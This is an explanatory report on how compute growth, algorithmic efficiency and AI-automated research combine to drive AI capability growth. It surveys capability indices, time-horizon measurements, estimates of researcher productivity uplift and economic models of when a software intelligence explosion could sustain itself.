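# Automated AI research and the link between compute growth and AI capability

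## Why growing compute has made AI progress look predictable

Automated AI research, or research automation, is the use of AI systems to develop AI. It ranges from partial help, such as writing code for a human researcher, to replacing the researcher altogether. The usual way of forecasting AI progress dates from a time when AI did little of this work. Developers trained each generation of models with several times more computing power than the last, and the models improved at a fairly steady rate. Forecasters could therefore estimate roughly how capable the next models would be from how much hardware companies planned to buy. If AI systems speed up the research itself, capability could rise faster than forecasters would expect from the hardware alone.

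### Compute, efficiency and their product

Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model. For frontier language models (the most capable of their day), it has grown about 5x a year since 2020 (90% interval 4x to 6x), doubling every 5.2 months, according to the research group Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard. Developers achieved this growth by running more chips in parallel, training for longer and buying better chips. Most of the growth comes from higher spending. The cost of a frontier training run rises about 3.5x a year, while a dollar spent on AI chips buys roughly 1.5x as much performance each year, and the two multiply to about 5x.

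Algorithmic progress is the other source of improvement. Better methods, data and software give more capability from the same compute. Researchers usually measure it by asking how much less compute a new method needs to reach an old level of capability. If a better recipe gets there with a third of the compute, then a developer who keeps the old budget now has, in effect, three times as much. Effective compute puts the two sources together:

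$$E = C \times A$$

Here C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency relative to some base year. Because E is a product, the logarithmic growth rates add:

$$\frac{d\ln E}{dt} = \frac{d\ln C}{dt} + \frac{d\ln A}{dt}$$

Suppose compute grows 4x a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3x. Effective compute then grows 12x a year, which is about 3.6 doublings, 2 from compute and 1.6 from efficiency. If algorithmic progress went twice as fast, efficiency would grow 9x a year and effective compute would grow 36x. That is about 5.2 doublings a year, only about 44% more than before, because compute still contributes only 2.

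The 3x in this example is the older standard figure, from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of models from 2012 to 2023. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) points out that the study covered only pre-training, the first and longest phase of training. Epoch AI's summary of the study, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, concludes that efficiency mattered less than scale over the decade. Newer estimates are higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho gives a best guess of about 10x a year including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x, and warns that the number might change from day to day. That is a personal view, but it is the closest available to a current Epoch figure. MIRI estimates 16x to 60x a year for models from 2023 to 2025, based on how fast the compute needed to match an existing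 level of capability falls.

With compute growing 5x a year and efficiency growing at Ho's best guess, effective compute now grows about 50x a year, though his interval allows anything from 10x to 250x. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from efficiency, as compute growth is known to within about a fifth. The two factors may also not be fully separate, since *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces much of the measured efficiency gain to methods that help only at large scale. This helps explain why forecasters relied on compute, which they could measure.

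### Three measures of capability

Effective compute is an input, so to show that AI progress follows it, researchers also need a measure of capability. Ordinary benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions or tasks) work poorly over long periods because early models score near zero on a hard benchmark, and a few years later every new model scores near 100%.

Epoch AI deals with this by combining benchmarks, 41 of them by the count in Epoch AI's *Overview*, into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and its statistical core is item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who had sat different papers. Each model *m* has a capability θ, and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *d* and a slope *a*. The expected score is

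$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b(\theta_m - d_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Overlaps in testing link the benchmarks. If one model has taken tests P and Q, and another has taken Q and R, their results on Q show how P and R compare, even though no model took both P and R. Epoch AI fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once to the whole table of scores. Its *Methodology* page explains that the fit uses neither release dates nor compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores alone. Epoch then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, is at 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, is at 150.

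Two benchmarks show the effect of the slope. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only 13 on ARC-AGI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with 166, according to figures in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. At 166, the formula gives expected scores of about 84% on WeirdML and 99% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is then almost useless for determining which of two models is better, so the index depends on harder tests.

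The ECI's zero and unit are arbitrary. A user would not notice a ten-point gain as twice a five-point gain, so the useful comparison is between points gained per year now and points gained per year before. The index's difficulty estimates also reflect what is hard for AI models, not for people, as Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) notes. A single overall score can hide that a model is much stronger in some areas than in others.

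Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced its own version of the ECI, the AECI, in April 2026, in the system card (the technical report that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos Preview. It uses the same equation with different data: about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public set, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. Anthropic can also place models it has not released on the scale. Outsiders cannot recompute the scores, and only a few shared benchmarks and models link the internal scores to the public ones, so AECI scores can't be read as ECI scores. The scale is also less precise at the top end, where most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview and left its score with wide error bars. To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits two straight lines to its frontier models' scores, one before and one after a chosen breakpoint, and divides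 the later slope by the earlier one.

The third measure, the time horizon, uses a familiar unit, human working time. It is the length of task that an AI model completes at a given success rate. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculates it. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt well over a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter version. The method is closely related to the ECI formula. The major difference is that METR uses human working time to fix a task's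 difficulty in advance, whereas the ECI infers difficulty from how AI models perform.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, and it does not mean that the model can do everything a person can do in two hours. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The people are also new to each task, more like a freelancer on the first day than an employee who knows the code. The tasks are mostly software, and horizons can be much shorter elsewhere. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, and put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and they are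 wider for recent models such as Claude Opus 4.5, which can do most of the tasks in the set. METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable on its current tasks, which seriously limits the measure in 2026.

### Compute and time horizons in step

The time horizon mattered to forecasters mainly because it grew at a regular rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that the time horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3x a year, and that growth may have sped up from 2024.

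Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) compared that trend with compute growth in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They estimated OpenAI's spending on training and experiments from its tax filings and Epoch's data, then converted the spending into compute with some guesswork about chips and prices. Between 2018 and 2025, OpenAI's research compute and its models' time horizons both grew almost exponentially and at nearly the same rate, roughly 3x to 4x a year.

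Two straight lines over the same seven years are weak evidence of anything, since a great deal in AI grew exponentially in those years. So Whitfill and colleagues supplied a reason why the lines should move together. Their model has two parts. First, the time horizon Y depends only on effective compute. Second, efficiency A improves through experiments, and experiments need compute. Writing X for experiment compute,

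$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}X^{\lambda}$$

where λ governs how much extra experiment compute helps and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Divide both sides by A, and the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to X^λ divided by A^β. That rate can hold steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which means that efficiency grows at λ/β times the rate of experiment compute. If training and experiment compute grow together, both terms in the growth of effective compute are then multiples of one number, the growth rate of total research compute. The horizon's growth rate is also a multiple of it, provided that a given percentage rise in effective compute always lengthens the horizon by the same percentage. Halve the growth of compute and the growth of the horizon halves too.

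That proviso can be tested with the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families. Each comes in several sizes with nearly the same recipe, so efficiency stays fixed within a family while compute varies. Across 30 data points, a single common slope explained about 91% of the variation in horizons, and 95% after a correction for how much data each model had seen. The slope was 0.45, which means that ten times the training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times longer. At that rate, a horizon that grows 3.3x a year needs effective compute to grow nearly 14x a year, close to the 12x in the earlier illustration. Whitfill and colleagues did not consider the test decisive. It covers only two families, most of the horizons are inferred from other benchmarks, and the line flattens somewhat at the upper end.

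Still, a result like this encouraged people to forecast from investment plans, because growth in compute can be seen years ahead. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, and Epoch AI already lists one, Meta's Hyperion, that it expects to hold the equivalent of 3.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips by January 2028. New ideas are much harder to foresee, but this model doesn't need a separate forecast for them, because in it efficiency follows compute. In late 2025, Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, and it predicted that progress would fall below the earlier trend. AI would reach 50% reliability on one-month tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 as a simple extension of the trend implied. At 80% reliability, the delay was seven years.

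The argument depends on the assumption that compute, not research labour, limits algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a software intelligence explosion, meaning self-sustaining acceleration from algorithmic progress alone, on roughly fixed hardware. When they added labour to the equation, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6x a year, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%. But that calculation counts only human staff. If AI systems do research work, the labour term can grow far faster than any company hires, and compute growth alone no longer determines how fast horizons grow.

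### What would count as a break

People who say that AI progress has "broken the trend" can mean very different things. The mildest claim is that one model is above the trend line. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* discusses Mythos Preview and lists several ordinary ways this can happen. The measurement may be a fluke, the company may have been behind and caught up, or it may have spent unusually heavily on one training run, which brings later progress forward but cannot be repeated at the same rate.

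A stronger claim is that the slope has become steeper and stayed so while compute growth has not changed. If capability rose faster because companies had started to increase compute by 8x a year, the old forecasting method would still work and would only need the new number. Something like a change of slope has already happened once. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that reasoning models, which produce long written working before they answer, brought both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times faster on three of four measures. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's report of November 2026 makes the same kind of claim about Anthropic, whose AECI scores have risen at about 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025.

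The strongest claim is that progress keeps accelerating, with each gain arriving sooner than the last. A feedback loop would produce this pattern if better models sped up research and faster research led to better models. The most extreme curve that Epoch fitted is hyperbolic, which means it reaches infinity at a finite date.

In a hypothetical case where a time horizon doubles every seven months, 4 more doublings would take 28 months, 8 would take 56 and 12 would take 84.

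| | 4 doublings | 8 doublings | 12 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend continues | 28 | 56 | 84 |
| One model lands a full doubling ahead, then the old slope resumes | 21 | 49 | 77 |
| Doubling time falls to 3.5 months and stays there | 14 | 28 | 42 |
| Each doubling takes 20% less time than the last | 21 | 29 | 33 |

Suppose a government plans to act when models reach a warning level, that the danger lies four doublings beyond it, and that writing rules and securing the models takes 18 months. On the old trend, the government has 28 months, which is enough. The jump takes away seven months once, leaving 21, which is still enough. With the steeper slope, the government has only 14 months and acts too late. It will also be too late for every later threshold four doublings away, because every interval has halved. The steepening curve is worse because its first four doublings take 21 months,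 as with the jump, so the first response succeeds and the policy looks sound. The next four doublings take about eight months, so a second 18-month response would come too late.

This is why only a lasting change of slope, or one that keeps growing, undermines the expectation that gradual progress leaves time to intervene. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the pace of progress determines how quickly the risks increase. A single jump can do harm, and one large enough to carry a model past both the warning level and the danger level would leave no time to intervene, but planners can guard against jumps by setting the warning level lower. A lower warning level also gives more time when the slope is steeper, although each doubling of the slope halves the number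 of months gained. If the curve keeps steepening, no fixed margin lasts for long.

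## How faster research work turns into faster capability growth

Suppose a researcher spends half of each week writing code and the other half on everything else, such as choosing experiments, reading results and talking to colleagues. If an AI system makes the coding instant and changes nothing else, the other half of the work still takes as long as it did before. Output at most doubles, however good the AI is at coding. More generally, if a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

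$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If half of the work becomes ten times faster, the whole speeds up by only about 1.8x, because the other half takes as long as before. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives an example in which human code review became the new bottleneck as engineers used Claude to produce more code.

Researchers who finish their tasks sooner still have to wait for experiments to run, so algorithmic progress speeds up less than their own work does. Algorithmic progress is also only part of what makes models better. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic staff recently rated themselves about 12 times as productive with AI, while the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier.

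### From faster tasks to faster researchers

Even the first number in the chain is hard to define, because "four times as productive" can mean several things. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, separates these meanings in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He prefers to ask how much faster everyone at a company would have to work, at everything including meetings, to do as well without AI. This measure is the closest to researcher uplift. Asking how many times more staff the company would need gives a larger number, because doubling the staff helps less than doubling everyone's speed.

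People more naturally ask how much longer their current work would take without AI, and that also gives a larger number. In April 2026 Greenblatt thought the answer might be anywhere from 3x to 20x at companies where he put the real gain in engineering at 1.6x. The numbers differ because people have changed what they work on. Suppose an engineer uses AI to build a dashboard in an hour that would have taken a week by hand. The engineer is about 40 times faster on that task, but the dashboard is worth less than a week of work if nobody would have spent a week on it. In a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) tried to separate speed from the value of the work by asking about both.

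Experiments can err in the other direction and understate the gain from AI. In METR's trials of AI coding tools, developers submit tasks and do some with AI and some without. METR (2026) found that 30% to 50% of the developers it surveyed were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. AI probably helps most with those tasks, so leaving them out now tends to lower the measured gain.

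### Greenblatt's estimate for early 2026

Greenblatt's figure of 1.6x comes from *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), a list of his best guesses about the state of the field at the start of April. The figure applied to OpenAI and Anthropic, and it covered design decisions and coordination with other engineers as well as coding. He thought the gain at these companies had been about 1.4x in January. He allowed for some loss of quality, since AI-written code was generally sloppier and people understood it less well. Yet he thought overall AI progress was only 1.15x to 1.2x as fast as it would have been without AI.

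He gave three reasons. Engineering is only part of research labour. Algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments as well as labour. And algorithmic progress accounts for perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress, with the rest coming from larger training runs and more spending on data.

Later that month, in the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt turned this reasoning into a formula. If AI multiplies what researchers can do by L and experiment compute rises by a factor of X, then

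$$\text{speed-up in algorithmic progress} = L^{0.55}X^{0.45}$$

$$\text{speed-up in AI progress} = \tfrac{2}{3}L^{0.55}X^{0.45} + \tfrac{1}{3}$$

The final third comes from larger training runs, which AI assistance doesn't change. AI tools don't supply extra chips either, so X is 1 when measuring only what the tools add. By then, Greenblatt guessed that engineering was going about 1.75x as fast and research labour as a whole 1.55x as fast. With those inputs, the gain shrinks as follows:

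| Stage | Speed-up from AI |
|---|---|
| Engineering | 1.75x |
| All research labour | 1.55x |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.27x |
| AI progress overall | 1.18x |

A 75% gain in engineering becomes an 18% gain in AI progress. The largest loss comes from the need for experiment compute, which cuts a 55% gain to 27%. Researchers' accounts give this step some support. Most of those interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that it takes a long time to learn whether an algorithmic change improved a model.

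Nobody has measured the exponent of 0.55 well. It is an elasticity, meaning that 1% more research labour makes algorithmic progress about 0.55% faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that elasticities multiply along a chain like this one, so a low value at any stage weakens the whole effect. Greenblatt's central value is 0.55, but he regards 0.3 and 0.7 as somewhat plausible too. If AI made researchers four times as fast, overall progress would be about 1.75x as fast with an exponent of 0.55, 1.3x with 0.3 and 2.1x with 0.7. The blogger Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt's forecast for 2026 was 1.15x to 1.3x. METR's finding for Anthropic in November was well above that range.

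### What eight times as much code implies

In a July 2026 note, METR researcher Thomas Kwa examined researcher uplift using a company's records instead of people's impressions. Anthropic had reported that its engineers merged 8x as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2024. The figure had been flat from 2021 to 2024, and by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code. Anthropic warned that 8x almost certainly overstated the true productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality. Kwa calculated what the 8x would imply for researcher uplift if the new code were as good as the old.

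His simplest model treats research output Y as a product of code and everything else:

$$Y = q_n^{\beta}\,q_o^{1-\beta}$$

Here q_n is the amount of code, q_o is the amount of other work, and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If code output rises by a factor of M and other work doesn't change, research output rises by a factor of M^β. Kwa took β to be a half, so when M is 8, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8x.

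This is above the 2x limit in the instant-coding example because Kwa's model gives extra code some value even when other work doesn't increase. If other work were a strict bottleneck, extra code would be useless unless other work also increased. Sensible researchers would then spend most of the time they saved on other work, and code output could at most double. Anthropic's code output rose eightfold, so Kwa concludes that the bottleneck is not strict. This only follows if people write the code because it is useful. Someone confident that other work is the bottleneck could instead conclude that much of the code is waste.

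Kwa also varied how easily code can replace other work, which economists call the elasticity of substitution.

| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speed-up per hour needed to explain 8x | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

When the elasticity is low, researchers respond to faster coding by spending less time on it and more on other work, so only an enormous speed-up per hour could explain eight times as much code. When it is high, they spend most of their time coding, and a much smaller speed-up is enough. The uplift is nearly the same in either case. This is partly luck, because to a first approximation the elasticity has no effect on the uplift when code output has risen by a factor of e² (about 7.4), which is close to 8.

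The share of time spent coding matters more, and Kwa set it at half only for simplicity. If coding had been a third of the job, the uplift would be the cube root of 8, or 2. His conclusion that uplift exceeds 2x therefore holds only if coding took more than a third of researchers' time before AI, even if new lines of code are as good as old ones.

The new lines are probably not as good. AI is likely to help more with low-stakes code than with code that an expensive training run depends on, and when Kwa allowed for this, the uplift fell to between 2.3x and 2.7x. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, the ten developers who had both tasks that allowed AI and tasks that didn't wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use it. Dividing the 8x by a middle value of 1.83 brings the uplift down to about 2x. Some of the new code works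 but hardly matters, such as a web page for watching long AI runs that Kwa's colleagues at METR built and would never have written by hand. Some people may also code more because it has become fun.

Kwa accepts all of these objections to some degree but doubts they are large enough. AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code at the end of 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level. Two quarters later, output per person was 8 times the old level, and he doubts newer models write much wordier code than the ones they replaced. His model also omits any speedup from AI on work other than coding. If AI made that work 1.3x as fast, an uplift of 2.8x would become 3.2x. Overall, he estimates an uplift of about 2.5x.

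His colleague Nate Rush thinks this puts too much weight on a single metric. Rush suggests that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5x. Kwa's simplest formula then gives an uplift of about 1.6x. Anthropic could narrow the gap between these estimates by checking how much of a sample of old and new code is padding and whether anyone uses it, but outsiders cannot.

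Kwa's and Greenblatt's estimates of uplift differ less when converted into overall AI progress. In Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 1.6x makes overall progress about 1.2x as fast, and 2.5x makes it about 1.4x as fast. The conflict is smaller still because Greenblatt was describing the start of April and Kwa the months after it. Kwa's estimate is also compatible with Anthropic's statement in April that AI had not come close to doubling the company's overall pace of progress.

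### Working backwards from a doubled rate

How much faster would algorithmic progress have to be for capability growth to double? In the earlier example, effective compute grows 12x a year, 4x from compute and 3x from efficiency. Doubling the logarithmic growth rate means fitting two years of that growth into one, and 12 times 12 is 144. If compute still grows only 4x, efficiency has to supply the remaining 36x. In logarithms,

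$$2(\ln 4 + \ln 3) - \ln 4 = \ln 36 \approx 3.58$$

$$\frac{\ln 36}{\ln 3} \approx \frac{3.58}{1.10} \approx 3.3$$

To double the rate of capability growth, algorithmic progress would have to go about 3.3 times as fast. This factor is 2 plus the ratio of compute's logarithmic growth to efficiency's, so it is smaller when efficiency is already growing faster. With the newer figures of 5x for compute and 10x for efficiency, it falls to 2.7. Across Anson Ho's interval for efficiency, it ranges from 4.3 to 2.4.

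In *Speed-up calculator*, Davidson runs the same calculation forwards, estimating how much faster software progress would be after AI had fully automated research, if the feedback from better AI to faster research were too weak to sustain an acceleration. His quick best guess is also 3.3x. If software accounts for half of AI progress, full automation might make overall progress only about 2.1x as fast, unless the feedback were stronger.

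With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 and no extra experiment compute, the 3.3x speedup in algorithmic progress needed to double overall AI progress takes a researcher uplift of about 8.6x. Greenblatt himself gets 5.3x because he attributes two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms, whereas the 4x and 3x growth rates imply 44%. Anthropic suggested in April that a doubling would need about ten times the uplift it observed. Greenblatt reads this as roughly 40x, since staff had reported 4x, and he is very sceptical of it. But 40x is not out of the question, because an exponent of 0.3, the lower of his two alternatives, gives about 50x when combined with the older growth rates. A reported uplift of 10x could therefore mean that progress has more than doubled or that it is far from doubling.

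All of this assumes that capability scores rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. Cunningham and colleagues find that the ECI has risen almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute over many orders of magnitude, gaining about 15 points for each tenfold increase. If efficiency gains count the same as added compute, 12x annual growth in effective compute should add about 16 points a year. GPT-5 scored 20 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out about 14 months earlier, a gain of about 17 points a year. The two rates agree reasonably well, though this comparison rests on only two models. If the line flattened at higher levels, doubling capability growth would require an even larger speed-up in algorithmic progress.

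Efficiency may not count the same as compute, however. Some methods help only at large scale, and Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case in which capability is

$$C = \min(A, T)\cdot T$$

Here C is capability, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Once A is larger than T, better algorithms add nothing until compute increases to match, so no speed-up in algorithmic progress could double capability growth for long. The real limit is probably much weaker, but 3.3x is too low to the extent that new methods need larger training runs to improve capability.

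Amdahl's law can also apply to the training process. If two necessary stages each use half of the compute, and AI researchers make one of them run on a tenth of the compute it used before, total efficiency improves only 1.8x, the same as in the coding example. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, but some of those areas have little room for improvement. For example, software that already gets half of the possible performance out of a chip can at most double its performance. AI could therefore produce a burst of rapid progress that ends when other parts of the process become the constraint.

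Even a large uplift may not raise the rate for long. Greenblatt's formula gives the speed-up at the moment researchers become more productive, before they have used up the easier ideas. In Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration, algorithmic efficiency triples each year while research effort, which combines staff and compute, also triples. If efficiency needs that much growth in effort to keep its usual pace, a one-time doubling of effort moves it ahead by about seven and a half months of normal progress, after which it returns to its old growth rate. Holding algorithmic progress at 3.3 times its old rate would require research effort to grow 36x every year. No company can hire that fast, so each generation of models would have to contribute far more to research than the one before.

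## When the acceleration would sustain itself

Once AI systems can do all of the research, a company can increase its research effort by running more copies of its models instead of hiring people. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimated how many automated researchers OpenAI could run on the chips it already has. The company can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models produce) per day, and models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million automated researchers. They allow for an error of a factor of ten in either direction, and they assume that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models.

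A bigger workforce raises the pace of research once. For progress to keep accelerating on the same chips, the workforce has to keep growing, which better software can make possible. If researchers halve the compute a model needs for a given job, the company can run twice as many copies. If they make training more efficient, the company can train a more capable model on the same hardware. Either way, a stronger workforce then looks for the next improvement. But the easiest improvements come first, so each one takes more work to find than the last.

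### The condition for acceleration

Economists describe this contest with a standard equation for how research produces new technology:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,L^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

The left side is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, A. On the right, L is research labour and c is a constant. Whitfill and colleagues' equation for efficiency has the same form but uses experiment compute instead of labour, so λ again measures how much extra input helps and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Most economists expect λ to be below 1 because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts.

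After full automation on fixed hardware, research labour grows in proportion to efficiency, so L = kA for some constant k. Substituting this into the equation gives

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,k^{\lambda}A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. The condition for a software intelligence explosion is therefore that

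$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} > 1$$

This r is the return to research, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. When r is above 1, each doubling of research effort increases the automated workforce by more than the next doubling requires. In most of the economy, r is far below 1. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites estimates of β between 2.4 and 3.1 for the United States since 1930, with λ set to 1. These estimates put r at about 0.3 to 0.4.

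Small differences in the exponents matter a great deal. Suppose β is 0.5 and the first doubling of efficiency after full automation takes one month. If λ is 0.6, r is 1.2, and each doubling takes 2^(−0.1), or about 93%, as long as the one before. Because the times shrink by a constant fraction, even an endless series of them has a finite sum:

$$1 + 0.933 + 0.933^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.933} \approx 15 \text{ months}$$

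If λ is 0.4, r is 0.8, and each doubling takes about 7% longer than the one before.

| Doublings completed | Gain in efficiency | Months needed if λ = 0.6 | Months needed if λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1,000x | 7.5 | 14 |
| 20 | about 1 million x | 11 | 42 |
| 30 | about 1 billion x | 13 | 98 |

The two cases look fairly similar for the first few months, but one reaches its thirtieth doubling in just over a year and the other takes about eight years.

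### Ceilings and delays

Taken literally, the λ = 0.6 case reaches infinite efficiency after 15 months, which is impossible. Researchers have to solve some problems in sequence, and chips can only run so fast, so r must eventually fall below 1. How much acceleration there is depends on when that happens.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates the remaining gains at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, or roughly 20 to 53 doublings. About four of those orders would bring AI training to the efficiency of human learning, and the rest would come from improving on human learning. Forethought calls this a massive uncertainty and says the estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork. In its model, r falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero when no gains remain.

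Under that rule, an r that starts at 1.2 drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the ceiling. In the λ = 0.6 case, the acceleration would end after about four doublings with the nearer ceiling and nine with the farther one. Research would then be about 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast as at the start, and would slow from there. If r stayed at 1.2 for 20 doublings, the pace would quadruple. Forethought acknowledges that its rule may lower r too quickly or too slowly. The choice of rule matters as much as the starting value.

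Delay is the other limit. The equation assumes that better software is used as soon as it exists. In the λ = 0.6 case, the twentieth doubling takes about eight days, but frontier training runs can take three months or more. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth cannot approach infinity at a finite date unless the time each loop takes rapidly approaches zero. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats delay as separate from the strength of the feedback and the rising difficulty of research.

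Developers could avoid some of the delay by improving an existing AI model instead of retraining it from scratch, and more efficient algorithms also shorten training runs. When Forethought modeled part of each efficiency gain going into faster training, its main conclusions still held.

### Estimates from human research

Nobody has watched a fully automated AI company at work, so estimates of r come mostly from research by people. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate, the benefit of extra researchers must have just offset the rising difficulty of new ideas. In the equation, this means that λ times the growth rate of labour equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. So

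$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{\text{growth rate of efficiency}}{\text{growth rate of research labour}}$$

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) collected evidence on the top of this fraction. The compute needed to train a system to a given standard had halved about every 16 months for image recognition, about every eight months for language models, and every 25 days for one game-playing system. The cost of running language models had fallen faster than the cost of training them, though some of that came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson estimated that the efficiency of language models had doubled about every six months, and compared the rates of progress with growth in the number of researchers. They concluded that efficiency had probably grown faster than research effort, which would put r above 1.

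In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) made separate estimates for several areas of AI, measuring labour in each by the number of people publishing papers. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) compares these estimates with other published values, including one that Erdil and colleagues derived from computer chess, and adds a new one.

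| Estimate | Main evidence | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | several areas of software | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Forethought | computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli | mainly the compute needed to run language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

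Most of the central estimates of r are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below 1. The estimates also share weaknesses, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. They come from years when compute was growing quickly, and some of the methods discovered in those years may work only because of that growth, in which case r would be lower on fixed hardware. But most estimates also leave out improvements made after pre-training, and including those would raise r.

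Tadepalli's figure is the most relevant to the size of an automated workforce, because it mainly measures how much compute a model needs to do a given task, which determines how many copies a company can run. By this measure, efficiency grows about 2.5x a year, while staff at leading AI companies grow about 2.4x. The ratio of their logarithms, r, is 0.92 divided by 0.86, or 1.07. With the same staff growth, Anson Ho's best guess of 10x a year for efficiency would give an r of 2.7, and his interval of 2x to 50x would give 0.8 to 4.5. Ho's figure is for training rather than running models, so it isn't a direct replacement. Still, the uncertainty about efficiency growth alone is wide enough to include both a loop that fades and one that accelerates very rapidly.

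Tadepalli also questions whether a single number is enough. The standard equation treats many mediocre researchers as equal to one brilliant one, which is implausible for AI research. Tadepalli's model therefore has two conditions for acceleration to sustain itself on fixed hardware. AI labour has to become cheaper fast enough, which is the r of 1.07, and the share of research that only humans can do has to shrink fast enough. The return for the second condition also has to exceed 1, and Tadepalli estimates it at 3.45 (range 0.60 to 8.22) from the growth of METR's time horizons. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading that as the probability of an explosion, because the input ranges were chosen to cover the published evidence. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than learning all the other inputs together.

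### How fast the explosion would be

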